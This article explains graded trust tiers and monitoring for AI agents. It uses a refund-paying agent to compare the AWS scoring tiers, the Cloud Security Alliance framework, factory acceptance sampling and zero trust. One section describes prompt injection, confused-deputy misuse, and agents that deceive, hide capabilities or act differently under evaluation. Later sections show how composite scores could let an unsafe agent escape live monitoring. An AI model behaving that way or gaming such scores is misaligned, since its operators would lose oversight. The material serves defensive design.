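# Graded trust and reduced monitoring for AI agents

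## Trust tiers and the kinds of scrutiny

Graded trust is the practice of sorting the users, programs or AI agents in a computer system into classes, called trust tiers, and checking the more trusted tiers less. Members of a tier share one set of permissions and one level of scrutiny, meaning all checking of their actions before, during and after they happen. A move to a tier with more permissions or less scrutiny is a promotion, and the reverse is a demotion. The practice is much older than AI. Banks give senior staff higher signing limits, and operating systems let their own code do things that a user's program may not.

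### An agent that pays refunds

An AI agent is a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. It is built around a large language model, which is trained on text and produces text in reply to text. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries list an agent's usual parts as the model, the tools it can call, outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine. An agent runs without continuous human intervention, and some agents can start others to do part of the work. The agencies warn that all this can happen faster than people can monitor it.

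An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads mail from customers, looks up their accounts, decides whether the shop owes them money and issues the payment. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The refund agent is a borderline case because each payment is small but the agent handles money and personal data.

If the shop's manager now decides to "trust the agent more", she may have any of four changes in mind.

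| What can change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions: what the agent is able to do | It can refund up to $50 | It can refund up to $500 |
| Prior approval: a person or program must allow an action before it runs | A clerk approves every payment | Payments go out without the clerk |
| Live monitoring: a person or program examines actions as they happen and can stop them | A program compares each payment with the order | No program makes the comparison |
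| Audit: someone examines all or a sample of the actions afterwards | An accountant reviews 20 cases in every 100 | The accountant reviews 2 in every 100 |

The shop can change the setting in any row without changing the other three. It can raise the limit from $50 to $500, take the clerk off the job, switch off the comparison program, or have the accountant audit fewer cases. It can also loosen one setting while tightening another, for example by removing the clerk and having the accountant review every case.

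The settings also protect against different things. A payment limit caps the loss from any single mistake. Approval can prevent a bad payment altogether, and monitoring can stop a run of them early. An audit finds the loss after the money has gone, so it helps most when the shop can still get it back. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list approval, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, and later audit as separate points of human control. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

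Tying the four settings together in a trust tier is convenient, but a promotion can then loosen a setting that nobody had a reason to loosen. If the clerk has agreed with the agent on nearly every small refund, that may be a reason to reduce the clerk's review, but it has little bearing on whether the limit should be $500.

### The older meaning of "trusted"

Computer security gave "trusted" a technical meaning, different from the everyday one, decades before today's AI agents existed. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted to keep information of several secrecy levels on one computer shared by users with different clearances. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, James Anderson (1972) explained why the machines of the day could not do this safely. Their hardware treated programs as belonging to two tiers of trust. It checked which parts of memory a user's program touched, but mostly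 did not check the operating system, which ran with the protection suspended because it needed to reach everything.

Every part of the privileged code therefore had to be correct, because an attacker who found one flaw in it could take over the machine. Operating systems already had more than 100,000 instructions, and Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate that much code.

Anderson proposed a reference monitor instead. Whenever a running program tries to reach data, another program or a device, the monitor checks whether the program's user is allowed that kind of access, such as reading or writing. Anderson set three conditions for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it on every access, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test. He explicitly included accesses by the operating system itself, so privileged code was no longer exempt from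 the checks.

A system with a reference monitor still requires trust, but that trust is concentrated in something people can inspect. Engineers came to call everything a system's security still depends on the "trusted computing base". In *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, Ross Anderson (2008) defines it as the components whose correct working is enough to enforce the security policy, or as those whose failure could breach it. He observes that builders often cannot make it much smaller than the whole core of the operating system plus quite a number of utilities.

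In 1973 Bell and LaPadula published a model of military secrecy for computers. Its two main rules were that a program may not read data above its own secrecy level and may not write data to a lower level. The second rule guarded against programs with a hidden purpose. Without it, an outsider could leave a useful-looking program where an administrator with a Secret clearance would run it, and the program could copy secrets to a place where the outsider could read them.

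But the rule against writing down, applied strictly, stops legitimate work. An intelligence analyst who edits a Top Secret paper into a Secret version needs a word processor that can read the Top Secret file and write a Secret one, which the rule forbids. Bell and LaPadula therefore allowed for "trusted subjects", programs exempt from the rule because they could be relied on not to compromise security. Landwehr, who surveyed the formal models for the US Naval Research Laboratory in 1981, complained that their model gave little guidance on which programs could be trusted. Builders had to choose between a severely limited system and one that relied heavily on exempt programs. Ross Anderson adds that the model leaves open how a system should protect the exempt word processor.

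The theory therefore covered what an exempt program could do, but not how designers could know that it deserved the exemption. The field calls a component trusted if the system's security depends on it, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. A designer can make a component trusted by deciding to rely on it, but needs evidence to find out whether it is trustworthy.

The Air Force's own practice shows how easily the two are confused. Many sites avoided the problem of users with different clearances by clearing everyone to the highest level on the machine. James Anderson remarked that this eliminated the threat from insiders "by definition". Vetting gives some evidence about people, but the software had no adequate defence if the vetting was wrong.

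The refund agent becomes trusted in the technical sense when the clerk stops approving its payments, whether or not it works well. The shop cannot establish that the agent is trustworthy in the way Anderson intended for his monitor, because a large language model is far too big to analyse completely. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also note that agents may act differently on prompts that look identical. The short piece of ordinary code that sits between the agent and the bank and refuses any payment over $50 is a better candidate for this kind of analysis.

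### How a trusted agent goes wrong

An agent is compromised, in the broad sense, whenever it no longer serves its operator's purpose. This can happen in four main ways, only some of which involve an attacker.

Someone may steal the agent's identity. Agents prove who they are to other services with secret keys or tokens, which thieves can get when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or guard them badly. A thief with the refund agent's key can order payments directly, and each one will be logged under the agent's name even though the agent did nothing wrong.

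Prompt injection attacks an agent through the text it reads, without tampering with its identity. An attacker hides instructions in a document, a web page or a letter, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. The refund agent cannot avoid this risk by ignoring text from strangers, because its job is to read it. The shop's instructions and the customer's complaint both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably identify which has authority.

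A third possibility is that someone has altered the model, the standing prompt that tells the agent its duties, or one of its tools. The six agencies describe a scenario similar to the shop's. An organisation adds another company's scheduling component to its customer-support agent and grants broad access at start-up without looking closely at the component's privileges. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent still uses stored permission decisions, the attacker can reach account-management functions that should have required a fresh check, and then move on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A change with no hostile intent, such as a supplier's routine update to the model, could also alter which refunds the agent treats as due.

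Finally, there is the agent's own conduct. It may simply make a mistake, such as paying the wrong customer. It may take its orders too far, as when an agent told to reduce complaints refunds everyone who complains. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical agent that turns off security updates because restarts would reduce its uptime. Or the agent may pursue a goal of its own. The agencies write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, including hiding their capabilities and intentions, and that agents may change their behaviour when they are under evaluation. If they do, watching an agent becomes a less reliable way to judge it.

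### The confused deputy

Several of these failures follow a pattern that security engineers call the confused deputy, in which an unprivileged person gets a privileged program to misuse its authority for them. The person may hide the instructions or make the request openly. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. It has permission to delete the logs, and nothing in the system checks whether the insider does too.

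James Anderson described this weakness in 1972. On most machines, a service function of the operating system could not determine which program had called it, so it could not check whether the request was proper. When the operating system acted on a user's behalf, he wanted it to have only that user's access. Under the same principle, the refund agent handling one customer's letter could look up only that customer's orders. This would limit the damage from a successful injection but not prevent one, since the customer could still talk the agent into an undeserved refund on a real order.

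A confused deputy is also hard to spot afterwards. In the agencies' scenario about a procurement agent, the attacker's actions run under a trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the attack is detected late.

### Two ways for a check to fail

Every form of scrutiny makes two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a check flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it misses. Suppose the refund agent issues 990 harmless refunds and 10 harmful ones, and the monitoring program flags 99 of the harmless refunds and 8 of the harmful ones. The program's false-positive rate is 99 out of 990, or 10 per cent, and its false-negative rate is 2 out of 10, or 20 per cent.

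Neither figure gives the share of alarms that are false. Harmless refunds are so much more common than harmful ones that 99 of that day's 107 alarms are false, even though the program wrongly flags only one harmless refund in ten. The shop can make the program less sensitive so that staff have fewer alarms to check, but the program will then usually miss more of the harmful refunds. Lighter monitoring for a trusted tier often means accepting more missed harm in return for less checking.

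### What should decide the level of scrutiny

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend trust scores (numbers computed from an agent's past conduct or present signals) that fall when an agent behaves oddly. They also recommend a fresh check of identity and authorisation for each request, and safeguards that depend on how much harm an action could do, how likely the harm is and whether anyone could reverse it. An organisation can combine these measures, but they support different levels of scrutiny when a refund agent with a clean record over the past year opens a stranger's attachment and then asks to pay out $5,000. There are three positions on how closely to check that payment, each based on different reasons.

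Supporters of trust earned by a record hold that an agent should gain lighter scrutiny through good conduct and lose it through bad.

Supporters of zero trust, which means verifying every request, argue that the system should check the $5,000 payment on its own merits, whatever the agent did last year.

Supporters of tiers based on consequence and exposure think scrutiny should depend on how much damage the agent could do and what untrusted material it has taken in. In this case, that means the size of the payment and the attachment from the stranger.

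## The case for trust earned by a record

Supporters of trust earned by a record object that most teams now give agents either full access or read-only access, and that neither suits the refund agent. With full access, it can pay out money on its first morning, before anyone has seen how it deals with a duplicated order or a customer who lies. With read-only access, it can look up the order, but a clerk still has to make every payment. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, calls the difference between what an agent could do and what its operator trusts it to do the agent's "trust gap". AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* proposes closing it by giving every agent very little authority at first, adding more after sustained good work and taking it away when the work gets worse.

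Part of the argument is that an agent's permissions should not be settled once, because its behavior can change. AWS points out that an agent can be accurate one day and invent things the next because somebody changed its prompt or updated its model. In ordinary access control, an administrator sets an account's permissions when creating it and leaves them in place, which is tolerable for a payroll program that does the same thing every day. An operator who keeps a running record of an agent's conduct can give it more authority when it does well and less when it does badly.

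Employers treat new clerks in much the same way. A shop starts a clerk with a low refund limit, such as $50, and raises it toward $5,000 as the clerk does good work. A strong interview isn't enough to raise the limit, and for roughly the same reason AWS puts every new agent in the lowest tier whatever its test results. Supporters can add that reviewers have limited time. A reviewer who has approved 2,000 of an agent's small refunds in a row without changing one could probably do more good by watching a newer agent.

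Edward Cheng, Jeshua Cheng and Alice Siu offer an academic version of this view in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026). An agent would advance by demonstrating reliability, from giving advice, through shared work and supervised tasks, to broad autonomy within a policy. They compare this path to the staged development of self-driving cars. People are less directly involved at each stage, but monitoring, audit and the power to intervene continue throughout. This condition matters because supporters of earned trust disagree about which kinds of scrutiny a good record should remove.

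### How the AWS design computes trust

AWS calls its design graduated autonomy. A scoring program gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 100, calculated over its latest 50 actions. When a new action enters this window, the oldest one drops out. The score is a weighted average of five measurements:

score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

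Accuracy measures whether the agent completed its tasks correctly. Safety covers respect for boundaries, use of only permitted tools, and detection of hostile content. Consistency is high when the agent's tool use matches its past pattern. Compliance reflects how well the agent reasons before acting and whether it kept to its guardrails. Efficiency falls when the agent retries needlessly or wastes resources.

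The score then determines the agent's tier. The last two columns of the table below apply AWS's rule that an agent enters a tier when its score is 5 points above the bottom of the tier's range and leaves when its score drops to the bottom.

| Tier | Score range | What the agent may do, and who checks | Enters at | Leaves at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list only, with two tools visible | Start | n/a |
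| T2, Supervised | 41 to 70 | Also write; a person approves high-risk actions | 46 | 41 |
| T3, Trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review | 76 | 71 |
| T4, Autonomous | 91 to 100 | Full access; audit afterwards only | 96 | 91 |

The system deliberately promotes agents slowly, requiring the score to stay above the entry mark for the whole window. It demotes them immediately if the safety measurement drops below a set floor or it detects a prompt injection.

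The gap between the promotion and demotion scores keeps an agent from switching repeatedly between tiers. If the refund agent's score varied between 69 and 73, a single boundary at 71 would make it gain and lose powers several times a day. Under the AWS rule, an agent with a score of 73 stays in its current tier, whether that is T2 or T3. A T3 agent that falls to 71 moves down and must reach 76 to return.

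How "slow" this is depends on what counts as an action and how busy the agent is. AWS scores every call to a tool, and one refund might take four calls to open the letter, fetch the account, compare the order and issue the payment. If each call counts as an action, 50 actions cover about a dozen refunds, and a busy shop could receive that many requests in one morning.

### Why safety has its own floor

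A weighted average lets a high score on one measurement make up for a low score on another. An agent that scores 0 for safety and 100 for everything else has a composite of 25 + 0 + 20 + 20 + 15 = 80. That exceeds the 76 needed to enter T3, the tier called "Trusted", so an agent with the worst possible safety score could be promoted from T2 by being accurate, predictable and quick.

AWS therefore sets a separate floor for safety. An agent whose safety score falls below it loses its tier, however high its composite score. This is a sound fix, but its effect depends on where the operator sets the floor, and AWS gives no figure. With perfect marks elsewhere, a safety score of 60 produces a composite of 92, which is enough to stay in T4, and a safety score of 80 produces 96, the entry mark for full access. An operator that set the floor at 50 would again be relying on the composite for every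 agent with a safety score above 50.

Human judgement also affects the safety score. The share of proposed actions that operators reject caps it, so a 30 per cent rejection rate limits safety to 70. An otherwise perfect agent would still have a composite score of 94, and if it were already in T4 it would stay there unless the safety floor were higher than 70. The cap also depends on operators seeing proposals before they are carried out, and an agent in T4 no longer has to submit any.

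Safety is also the only measurement with a floor. A refund agent that got every refund wrong but was perfect in all other respects would score 75, which is too low to enter T3 but high enough to stay there. In practice such an agent would surely lose marks elsewhere too. But errors cause much of the damage when a program pays out money, so a shop that copied AWS's weights might want to set a floor for accuracy as well.

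### Enforcement outside the agent

The score would be of little use if the agent could ignore its tier. AWS routes every tool call through a gateway that runs outside the agent's own process. The gateway applies rules written in Cedar, a language for access policies. It blocks any action that a rule forbids, even if other rules permit it, and any action that no rule permits.

While an agent is on probation, a rule blocks every tool action that writes, executes or deletes. Promotion removes the rule and demotion restores it. The system looks up the agent's current tier at each call, so a demotion takes effect the next time the agent tries to act. The gateway also leaves forbidden tools off the list that the agent sees, on the theory that an agent is unlikely to call a tool it has never seen.

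The gateway resembles James Anderson's reference monitor, since the agent can't easily tamper with it or avoid it, and people can read and test its rules. The scoring program is harder to analyse, and some of its inputs come from the agent, such as the confidence it states and the reasons it gives before acting. If the scoring program assigns the wrong tier, the gateway will still reliably enforce it.

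AWS adds further checks to the gateway. Before each call, code inside the agent's process looks for known injection phrases, passwords and keys in outgoing data, and destructive tools. It also compares the call with the agent's usual pattern. One matching injection phrase blocks the call and lowers the agent's trust level. AWS describes these checks as fast first filters that need the gateway behind them, which seems right because an injection with new wording would match no known phrase.

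After each call, the system records the agent's reasoning, the tool it chose, the rule that applied, the result and the effect on the score. It also saves the state before the action so that operators can undo a mistake. That may be enough to correct a wrongly edited customer account, but restoring the saved state does not bring back money sent to a stranger's bank account.

When anyone changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions, a separate automatic gate tests the new version on cases that include prompt injections and attempts to extract data. A single unauthorised tool call stops the release. AWS does not say whether a version that passes inherits the tier of the version it replaces. If it does, the new version's tier rests on the old version's record. The design also has seeded tests, an emergency stop, and a rule that a delegated action gets the lowest tier in its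 delegation chain.

### The Agentic Trust Framework

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a second scheme in February 2026, Josh Woodruff's *The Agentic Trust Framework*. Woodruff presents it as an application of zero trust, in which no agent deserves trust by default and verification never ends. But the framework centers on four levels of trust that agents earn. Woodruff names the levels after human jobs so that managers will think of agents as "digital employees".

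| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Minimum time before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read, analyse and report | Oversee it continuously | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Recommend actions, and carry them out once approved | Approve every action | 4 weeks |
| Senior | Carry out approved types of action within limits | Receive notice after each action | 8 weeks |
| Principal | Act on its own within an approved domain | Keep strategic oversight and take the unusual cases | No higher level |

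An agent needs at least 14 weeks to climb from Intern to Principal. Woodruff lists automated customer refunds, within limits, as work for a Senior agent, so the shop's agent would spend at least six weeks reading and recommending before it issued one on its own. AWS's window is measured in actions, so a busy agent can fill it in a morning. Woodruff counts weeks instead, and an agent in a quiet shop could complete eight of them having handled very few cases.

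Time is only part of one of the five gates that an agent must pass at each promotion:

- **Performance.** The agent must have been available more than 99 per cent of the time to become a Junior, 99.5 per cent to become a Senior and 99.9 per cent to become a Principal. Its recommendations or actions must be more than 95 per cent accurate for promotion to Senior and more than 99 per cent for Principal.
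- **Security validation.** Every promotion requires a vulnerability assessment and an audit of the configuration. Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, begins with promotion to Senior. Adversarial testing becomes compulsory only for Principal.
- **Business value.** The organisation must define what success means and measure a starting point. From Senior upwards it must also calculate the return on its investment.
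- **Incident record.** The agent must have had no critical incidents at its current level. From Senior upwards, staff must also have completed root-cause analysis and verified the remedies.
- **Governance sign-off.** The technical owner and the business owner approve every promotion. The security team joins them for Senior, and a risk committee for Principal.

An agent must pass all of these gates to be promoted, so even superb accuracy can't make up for one critical incident. AWS applies this rule only to safety. People must also sign off on each promotion, whereas AWS derives the tier from the score. This lets a security officer delay a promotion for a reason the measurements don't capture, such as the shop's plan to change its payment provider soon.

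The accuracy threshold is weaker than it sounds. At 100 refunds a day, a Junior agent makes 2,800 recommendations in four weeks and could still pass with almost 140 of them refused. Woodruff also expresses the Junior threshold as the rate at which people accept the agent's recommendations, so a tired clerk who approves everything would give the agent a flawless record. He himself names approval fatigue as one of the main risks at that level.

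The timing of adversarial testing is even odder. The refund agent reads letters from strangers and, as a Senior, pays out money based on them, but no gate requires testing it against hostile letters until it is about to become a Principal. A thorough penetration test might include such letters, but the gate does not specify that. AWS handles this better by running adversarial cases at every change, even while an agent is on probation.

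### What scrutiny remains at the top

The AWS and Cloud Security Alliance schemes both widen agents' permissions and remove the need for prior approval, but they differ on live monitoring. AWS's table describes T4, its highest tier, as "Full access. Post-hoc audit only." The Cloud Security Alliance lets a Principal agent work without prior approval only if the operator supplies continuous behavioural monitoring, real-time anomaly scoring and complete audit trails. Any significant incident demotes the agent automatically.

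AWS's phrase "audit only" probably overstates the difference between T3 and T4. AWS filters every tool call beforehand and scores it afterwards, and it exempts no tier, so the phrase most likely describes the human share of the work. The tiers still differ in that the system flags anomalies for somebody to review in T3, a provision that T4 lacks. If the refund agent, now in T4, began sending many small payments to one bank account at night, its consistency score would fall. But unless the behaviour also pushed its safety score below the floor or its composite score down to 91, nobody would be required to look until the audit.

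Elsewhere, AWS recommends the opposite. Its *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four classes by how independently they act and assigns the strongest controls to the most independent class: advanced behavioural monitoring, anomaly detection and automatic containment. It also calls for more human review, through regular auditing, as independence grows. Woodruff matches his four levels to these classes, which helps explain why his Principal agents get more monitoring than his Interns.

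The Alliance's arrangement is the more defensible of the two. A long run of approved refunds suggests that the clerk's approval adds little. It is a much weaker reason to stop monitoring, because once the clerk is gone, live monitoring might catch a change in the agent's behavior before the money leaves. Direct human participation can shrink while the records and alarms stay, and this part of Cheng and colleagues' framework makes sense even if they are wrong about other parts.

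### The factory precedent

Manufacturers and their customers have used a formal version of earned trust for decades. A factory delivers goods in batches, called lots. The customer checks a random sample from each lot instead of every item, and accepts the lot if the number of defective items in the sample is no higher than a fixed acceptance number. The acceptance number is based on an acceptance quality limit, the worst average defect rate that still counts as satisfactory.

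The supplier's recent lots determine how strictly the customer inspects. Inspection starts at the normal level. Tightened inspection applies a stricter criterion, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. FAO's *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling Plans*, a guide to sampling food, states that the smaller sample makes it harder to tell good lots from bad.

The best-known rules for moving between these levels are in ISO 2859-1, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. *Acceptance Sampling*, documentation from the business-software company IFS, sets out the 1999 edition's rules in full.

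| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Reduced | Switching score of at least 30, steady production, and approval by the responsible authority |
| Reduced | Normal | One lot fails, production becomes irregular, or other conditions call for it |
| Normal | Tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Tightened | Sampling stops | Five lots fail while tightened inspection is in force |
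| Sampling stopped | Tightened | Quality has improved and the responsible authority approves |

The switching score is in effect a demanding trust score. When the customer draws one sample per lot and the acceptance number is 2 or more, a lot adds 3 points only if it would also have passed under the next stricter quality limit. Otherwise the score returns to zero. IFS gives the example of a sample of 125 items with an acceptance number of 2. The inspector finds one defective item, which the next stricter limit would also have allowed, so the lot earns 3 points. Had the inspector found two, the customer would still have accepted the lot, but the score would have returned to zero. When the acceptance number is 0 or 1, each accepted lot adds 2 points and a rejected lot resets the score.

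A supplier therefore needs 10 very good lots in a row, or 15 under the plans with the smallest acceptance numbers, to qualify for reduced inspection, and a single failure ends it. AWS's rolling average has no such reset. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) had a similar rule, which required 10 accepted lots in a row with a low total of defects, as well as steady production. In January 2026, ISO replaced its 1999 text with *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). The new text also allows inspectors to skip randomly chosen lots from a qualified supplier altogether, and lists no other change to the switching rules among its main revisions.

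The shop could borrow this system almost unchanged. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) lists records and administrative procedures among the method's uses. If each day's refunds form a lot, the accountant begins with a normal random sample. After 10 or 15 good days, she may take a smaller one. She returns to the normal sample after one bad day and moves to tightened inspection after two bad days within five. After five failures under tightened inspection, she stops using sampling until someone has corrected the fault.

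### Why it works for defects

The rules assume a stable process. The Department of Defense bases its method on events that recur with some regularity when lots come from "a stable environment", and ISO limits its standard to one producer using one production process, so a factory with two processes needs a separate record for each. If the same machine makes the same bolt from the same steel, the last 10 lots are good evidence about the eleventh. When production becomes irregular, reduced inspection ends even if no lot has failed, because the evidence may no longer apply. By that standard, a refund agent with a new prompt or a new model is a new production process, and its record ought to start again.

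Suppliers have a financial reason to keep quality up. ISO's 1999 edition describes its purpose as putting "economic and psychological pressure" on the supplier, who suffers when a customer refuses a batch and saves when inspection gets lighter. An agent loses no money when a refund is refused. The company that built it could feel the pressure if the contract passes the cost on, but a shop that built its own agent would be putting pressure on itself.

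Bolts also do not respond to inspection. A worn tool produces the same share of bad bolts whether the customer examines 125 of them or fewer, so a random sample still represents the lot. A thief who writes to the refund agent, however, can choose which day to write and how to word the request.

Reduced inspection is also a narrower reward than promotion in either agent scheme. The only change is a smaller inspection sample. The quality limit stays the same, and the supplier gains no new power over the customer's stock or bank account. AWS and the Cloud Security Alliance both change the agent's tools and the amount of review in one step, and the factory rules offer no precedent for changing both at once.

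The switching rules also don't let a supplier offset one kind of defect against another. The Department of Defense separates defects into minor, major and critical, the last being those that could endanger people or disable a ship or an aircraft, and applies the rules to each class independently. A spotless record on paintwork therefore does not reduce the inspection of brakes. The Department says its plans suit defect rates of 0.01 per cent (one item in 10,000) or more. They were designed for faults common enough to turn up in samples, whereas a takeover of the refund agent might happen once in several years.

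The precedent supports having the accountant check a smaller sample for ordinary mistakes, such as refunds of the wrong amount, as long as the agent and its work stay the same. It gives much less support to raising the payment limit or watching less closely for theft.

### Results from use

Both agent schemes are published designs with almost no evidence that they work. AWS reports no deployment results, such as the rate of harmful actions before and after promotion or the number of demotions that came too late. It offers its weights and tier boundaries as a starting template, without data to justify giving accuracy a weight of 25 per cent or starting full access in the nineties. Cheng and co-authors illustrate their framework with an agent that answers customers' email, and state that the example is neither a production deployment nor an empirical evaluation. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*,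 Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) review research on agents up to mid-2026 and propose their own sequence of trust gates, which they also describe as not yet empirically validated.

The one case from practice comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's account. After a near miss with an automated workflow that had too many privileges, an unnamed healthcare IT team introduced an agent as an Intern for two weeks, promoted it to Junior, and measured its recommendations over the next four weeks. Staff approved more than 95 per cent of them without modification. Woodruff also reports faster work but gives no figure. He is the founder and chief executive of MassiveScale.AI, which sells help with implementing the framework. Even if the approval figure is right, it comes from a period when a person still had to approve every action, and the account ends before the team let the agent act alone.

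## The case for verifying every request

Supporters of zero trust argue that whoever takes control of an agent also gains its standing trust, meaning the permissions and light checking that carry over from one day to the next. If the refund agent has spent a year earning the right to pay out $5,000 without a clerk's approval, a thief who steals its key gets that right immediately. Supporters therefore say an organisation should grant as little standing trust as it can, judge each request on what it knows at that moment, and watch its most privileged agents most closely because they can do the most harm.

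The argument grew out of the failure of an older arrangement, in which companies put a firewall around their networks and trusted nearly everything inside. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, pointed out that an attacker who gets past the firewall has fairly easy access to the privileged internal network. Google responded by doing without a privileged network and moving its company applications onto the internet.

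Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) give the standard account of this approach in *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They tell designers to assume that an attacker is already inside the network. They compare the older arrangement to an airport, where everyone who passes one checkpoint is then trusted in the boarding area. Zero trust shrinks the area behind each checkpoint as far as possible. For the shop, that would mean checking requests at the payment service itself, so an agent that had passed a check to read customer accounts would need to pass another to move money.

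### One refund request, step by step

Rose and colleagues divide access control among three components. A policy engine decides whether to allow access. A policy administrator then instructs the policy enforcement point, which sits between the agent and the service it requests, to open or close the connection.

Suppose the refund agent opens a stranger's attachment and then asks to pay out $5,000. It cannot reach the payment service directly, so its request goes to the enforcement point, which forwards it through the administrator to the engine. The engine can use five kinds of information.

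| Input to the policy engine | What it might contain in this case |
|---|---|
| The request | A payment of $5,000, and the software that is asking for it |
| Records about the requester | The agent's identity and privileges and, in some versions, its past behaviour |
| Records about the machine and software | Whether the agent's server has current patches and runs the approved programs |
| The service's own requirements | A matching order, and stronger proof of identity for large payments |
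| Threat intelligence | Warnings about attacks now in progress |

The engine logs its decision. If it allows the payment, the administrator issues a credential for this session, and the enforcement point opens the connection and monitors it while it is open. The administrator can pause the connection for a fresh check or end it after a security alert. The three components exchange messages on a separate channel that the agent cannot reach directly, which makes it harder for a hijacked agent to forge an approval.

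This is much more complicated than James Anderson's reference monitor. A careful engineer might be able to test the enforcement point thoroughly, but a wrong entry in any of the databases can still produce a wrong decision. Rose and colleagues also warn that an organisation could stop functioning if its policy engine or administrator became unreachable.

### The trust algorithm

The policy engine reaches its decision through what Rose and colleagues call a trust algorithm. They describe two choices in designing one.

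The first choice is whether to use criteria or a score. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition the organisation has set for that resource. The shop might require a valid key, fully patched and approved software, and an order at least as large as the refund. A score-based algorithm adds up weighted values and compares the total with a threshold, which can be higher for more sensitive actions.

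Suppose the shop gives up to 40 points for the key, 30 for the software and 30 for the matching order. It requires more than 65 points for refunds up to $500 and more than 90 for anything larger. If the agent's server lacks a minor patch, the software might earn only 15 points, for a total of 85. The shop would then allow a $45 refund but refuse the $5,000 payment, whereas it would refuse both under the criteria-based version.

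The score is more flexible, but it has the weakness that AWS addressed with a safety floor. An agent running software that nobody approved would earn 40 + 0 + 30 = 70 points and could keep issuing small refunds. A shop that uses scores would benefit from also keeping a few absolute conditions.

The other choice is whether to consider the requester's history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request alone, which is faster but can miss an attack that stays within the requester's permissions. If a thief used the refund agent's key to order 300 refunds of $45 overnight, each request might pass. A contextual algorithm compares the request with recent behaviour, so it could respond to the number of refunds or the hour. In an example from Rose and colleagues, a contextual algorithm may send an alert if a human-resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day suddenly opens more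 than 100.

They think a trust algorithm should ideally be contextual, though not every organisation has the infrastructure for it. They also expect the system to wrongly refuse some legitimate requests during an initial tuning period. Repeatedly asking people to prove their identity during ordinary work can make a system hard to use, and the burden of checking everything seriously limits the approach.

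"Every request" is a slight exaggeration. Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of per-request decisions, but one of their principles allows access to be granted per session, based on an evaluation that may have happened only "sometime recently". If the refund agent's session began at nine and it opened the attachment at eleven, the check at nine did not take the attachment into account. Another principle calls for continual monitoring and possible new checks during a session, triggered by events such as a request for a new resource or unusual activity. A shop that relied on those triggers would have to make sure that reading a stranger's attachment was one of them. Alternatively, it could treat each payment as its own session.

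### Google's tiers for devices

Zero trust still allows trust tiers. Google used them in BeyondCorp, the project that Ward and Beyer introduced, to control which employee devices could reach which company services.

Google at first had two tiers of trust. It gave digital certificates only to trusted devices and trusted any device that held a valid one (Google, 2019). It later wanted finer distinctions, partly so that trust could build up, so it moved to a system that initially had four tiers. More tiers allow more precise access rules, but Google found that they also confuse employees and the engineers who run the services.

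Each service has a minimum tier that reflects the sensitivity of its data. According to Google's *Mobility best practice in connected workspaces*, a service can also set different minimums for different functions, such as reading and writing. The shop could similarly let an agent at a low tier look up orders but require a higher tier to issue a refund.

*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up with the same main title, explains how Google graded the devices. A program called the Trust Inferer examined dozens of details about each device, such as whether its disk was encrypted and whether it had the latest security patches, and then set the highest tier the device could use. The program re-evaluated a device when its state changed or when updates from it failed to arrive.

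| What the system found | What could happen to the device |
|---|---|
| Some non-critical patches missing | It dropped to an intermediate tier and lost some business applications |
| A critical patch missing, or antivirus software reporting an infection | It could contact only the services that would repair it |
| The device's certificate installed on a second device | The system lowered its tier |
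| The device known to be lost or stolen | It lost access to all company resources |

New grades usually reached the gateways in less than a second, although some information took several minutes because the system checked for it only periodically. Google could also lower a device's tier before the device made a request, as it did for devices that might be vulnerable to Stagefright, an Android security flaw.

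Devices in higher tiers could access more sensitive data, so Google checked more often whether their users were present and made their credentials expire sooner. A device might have to install the latest operating-system update within a few business days to keep a high tier, while lower tiers allowed more time. Google therefore advised giving each device the lowest tier it needed, so that its user would face fewer interruptions. AWS does roughly the reverse, requiring human approval in its second tier and auditing its top tier afterward.

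The system depended heavily on accurate records. Typing errors, swapped parts and missing identifiers could make a device lose access, and Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their applications. They believe BeyondCorp substantially improved Google's security, but they report no comparison of breaches before and after. The evidence that the design worked is therefore mostly the judgement of the people who built it, although they did run it across a large company.

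### What a good past is worth

A BeyondCorp tier reflects a device's current condition. A laptop loses its high tier when it misses a critical patch, even after three years of perfect maintenance. AWS instead uses a rolling average, so one bad action may have little effect on an agent's standing unless it breaks the safety rules.

The two approaches overlap. AWS looks up an agent's tier at every call, and a contextual trust algorithm also uses the agent's history. But under earned trust, a year of correct $45 refunds is a reason to check the agent less, while a contextual algorithm uses that year as a baseline against which a $5,000 request stands out.

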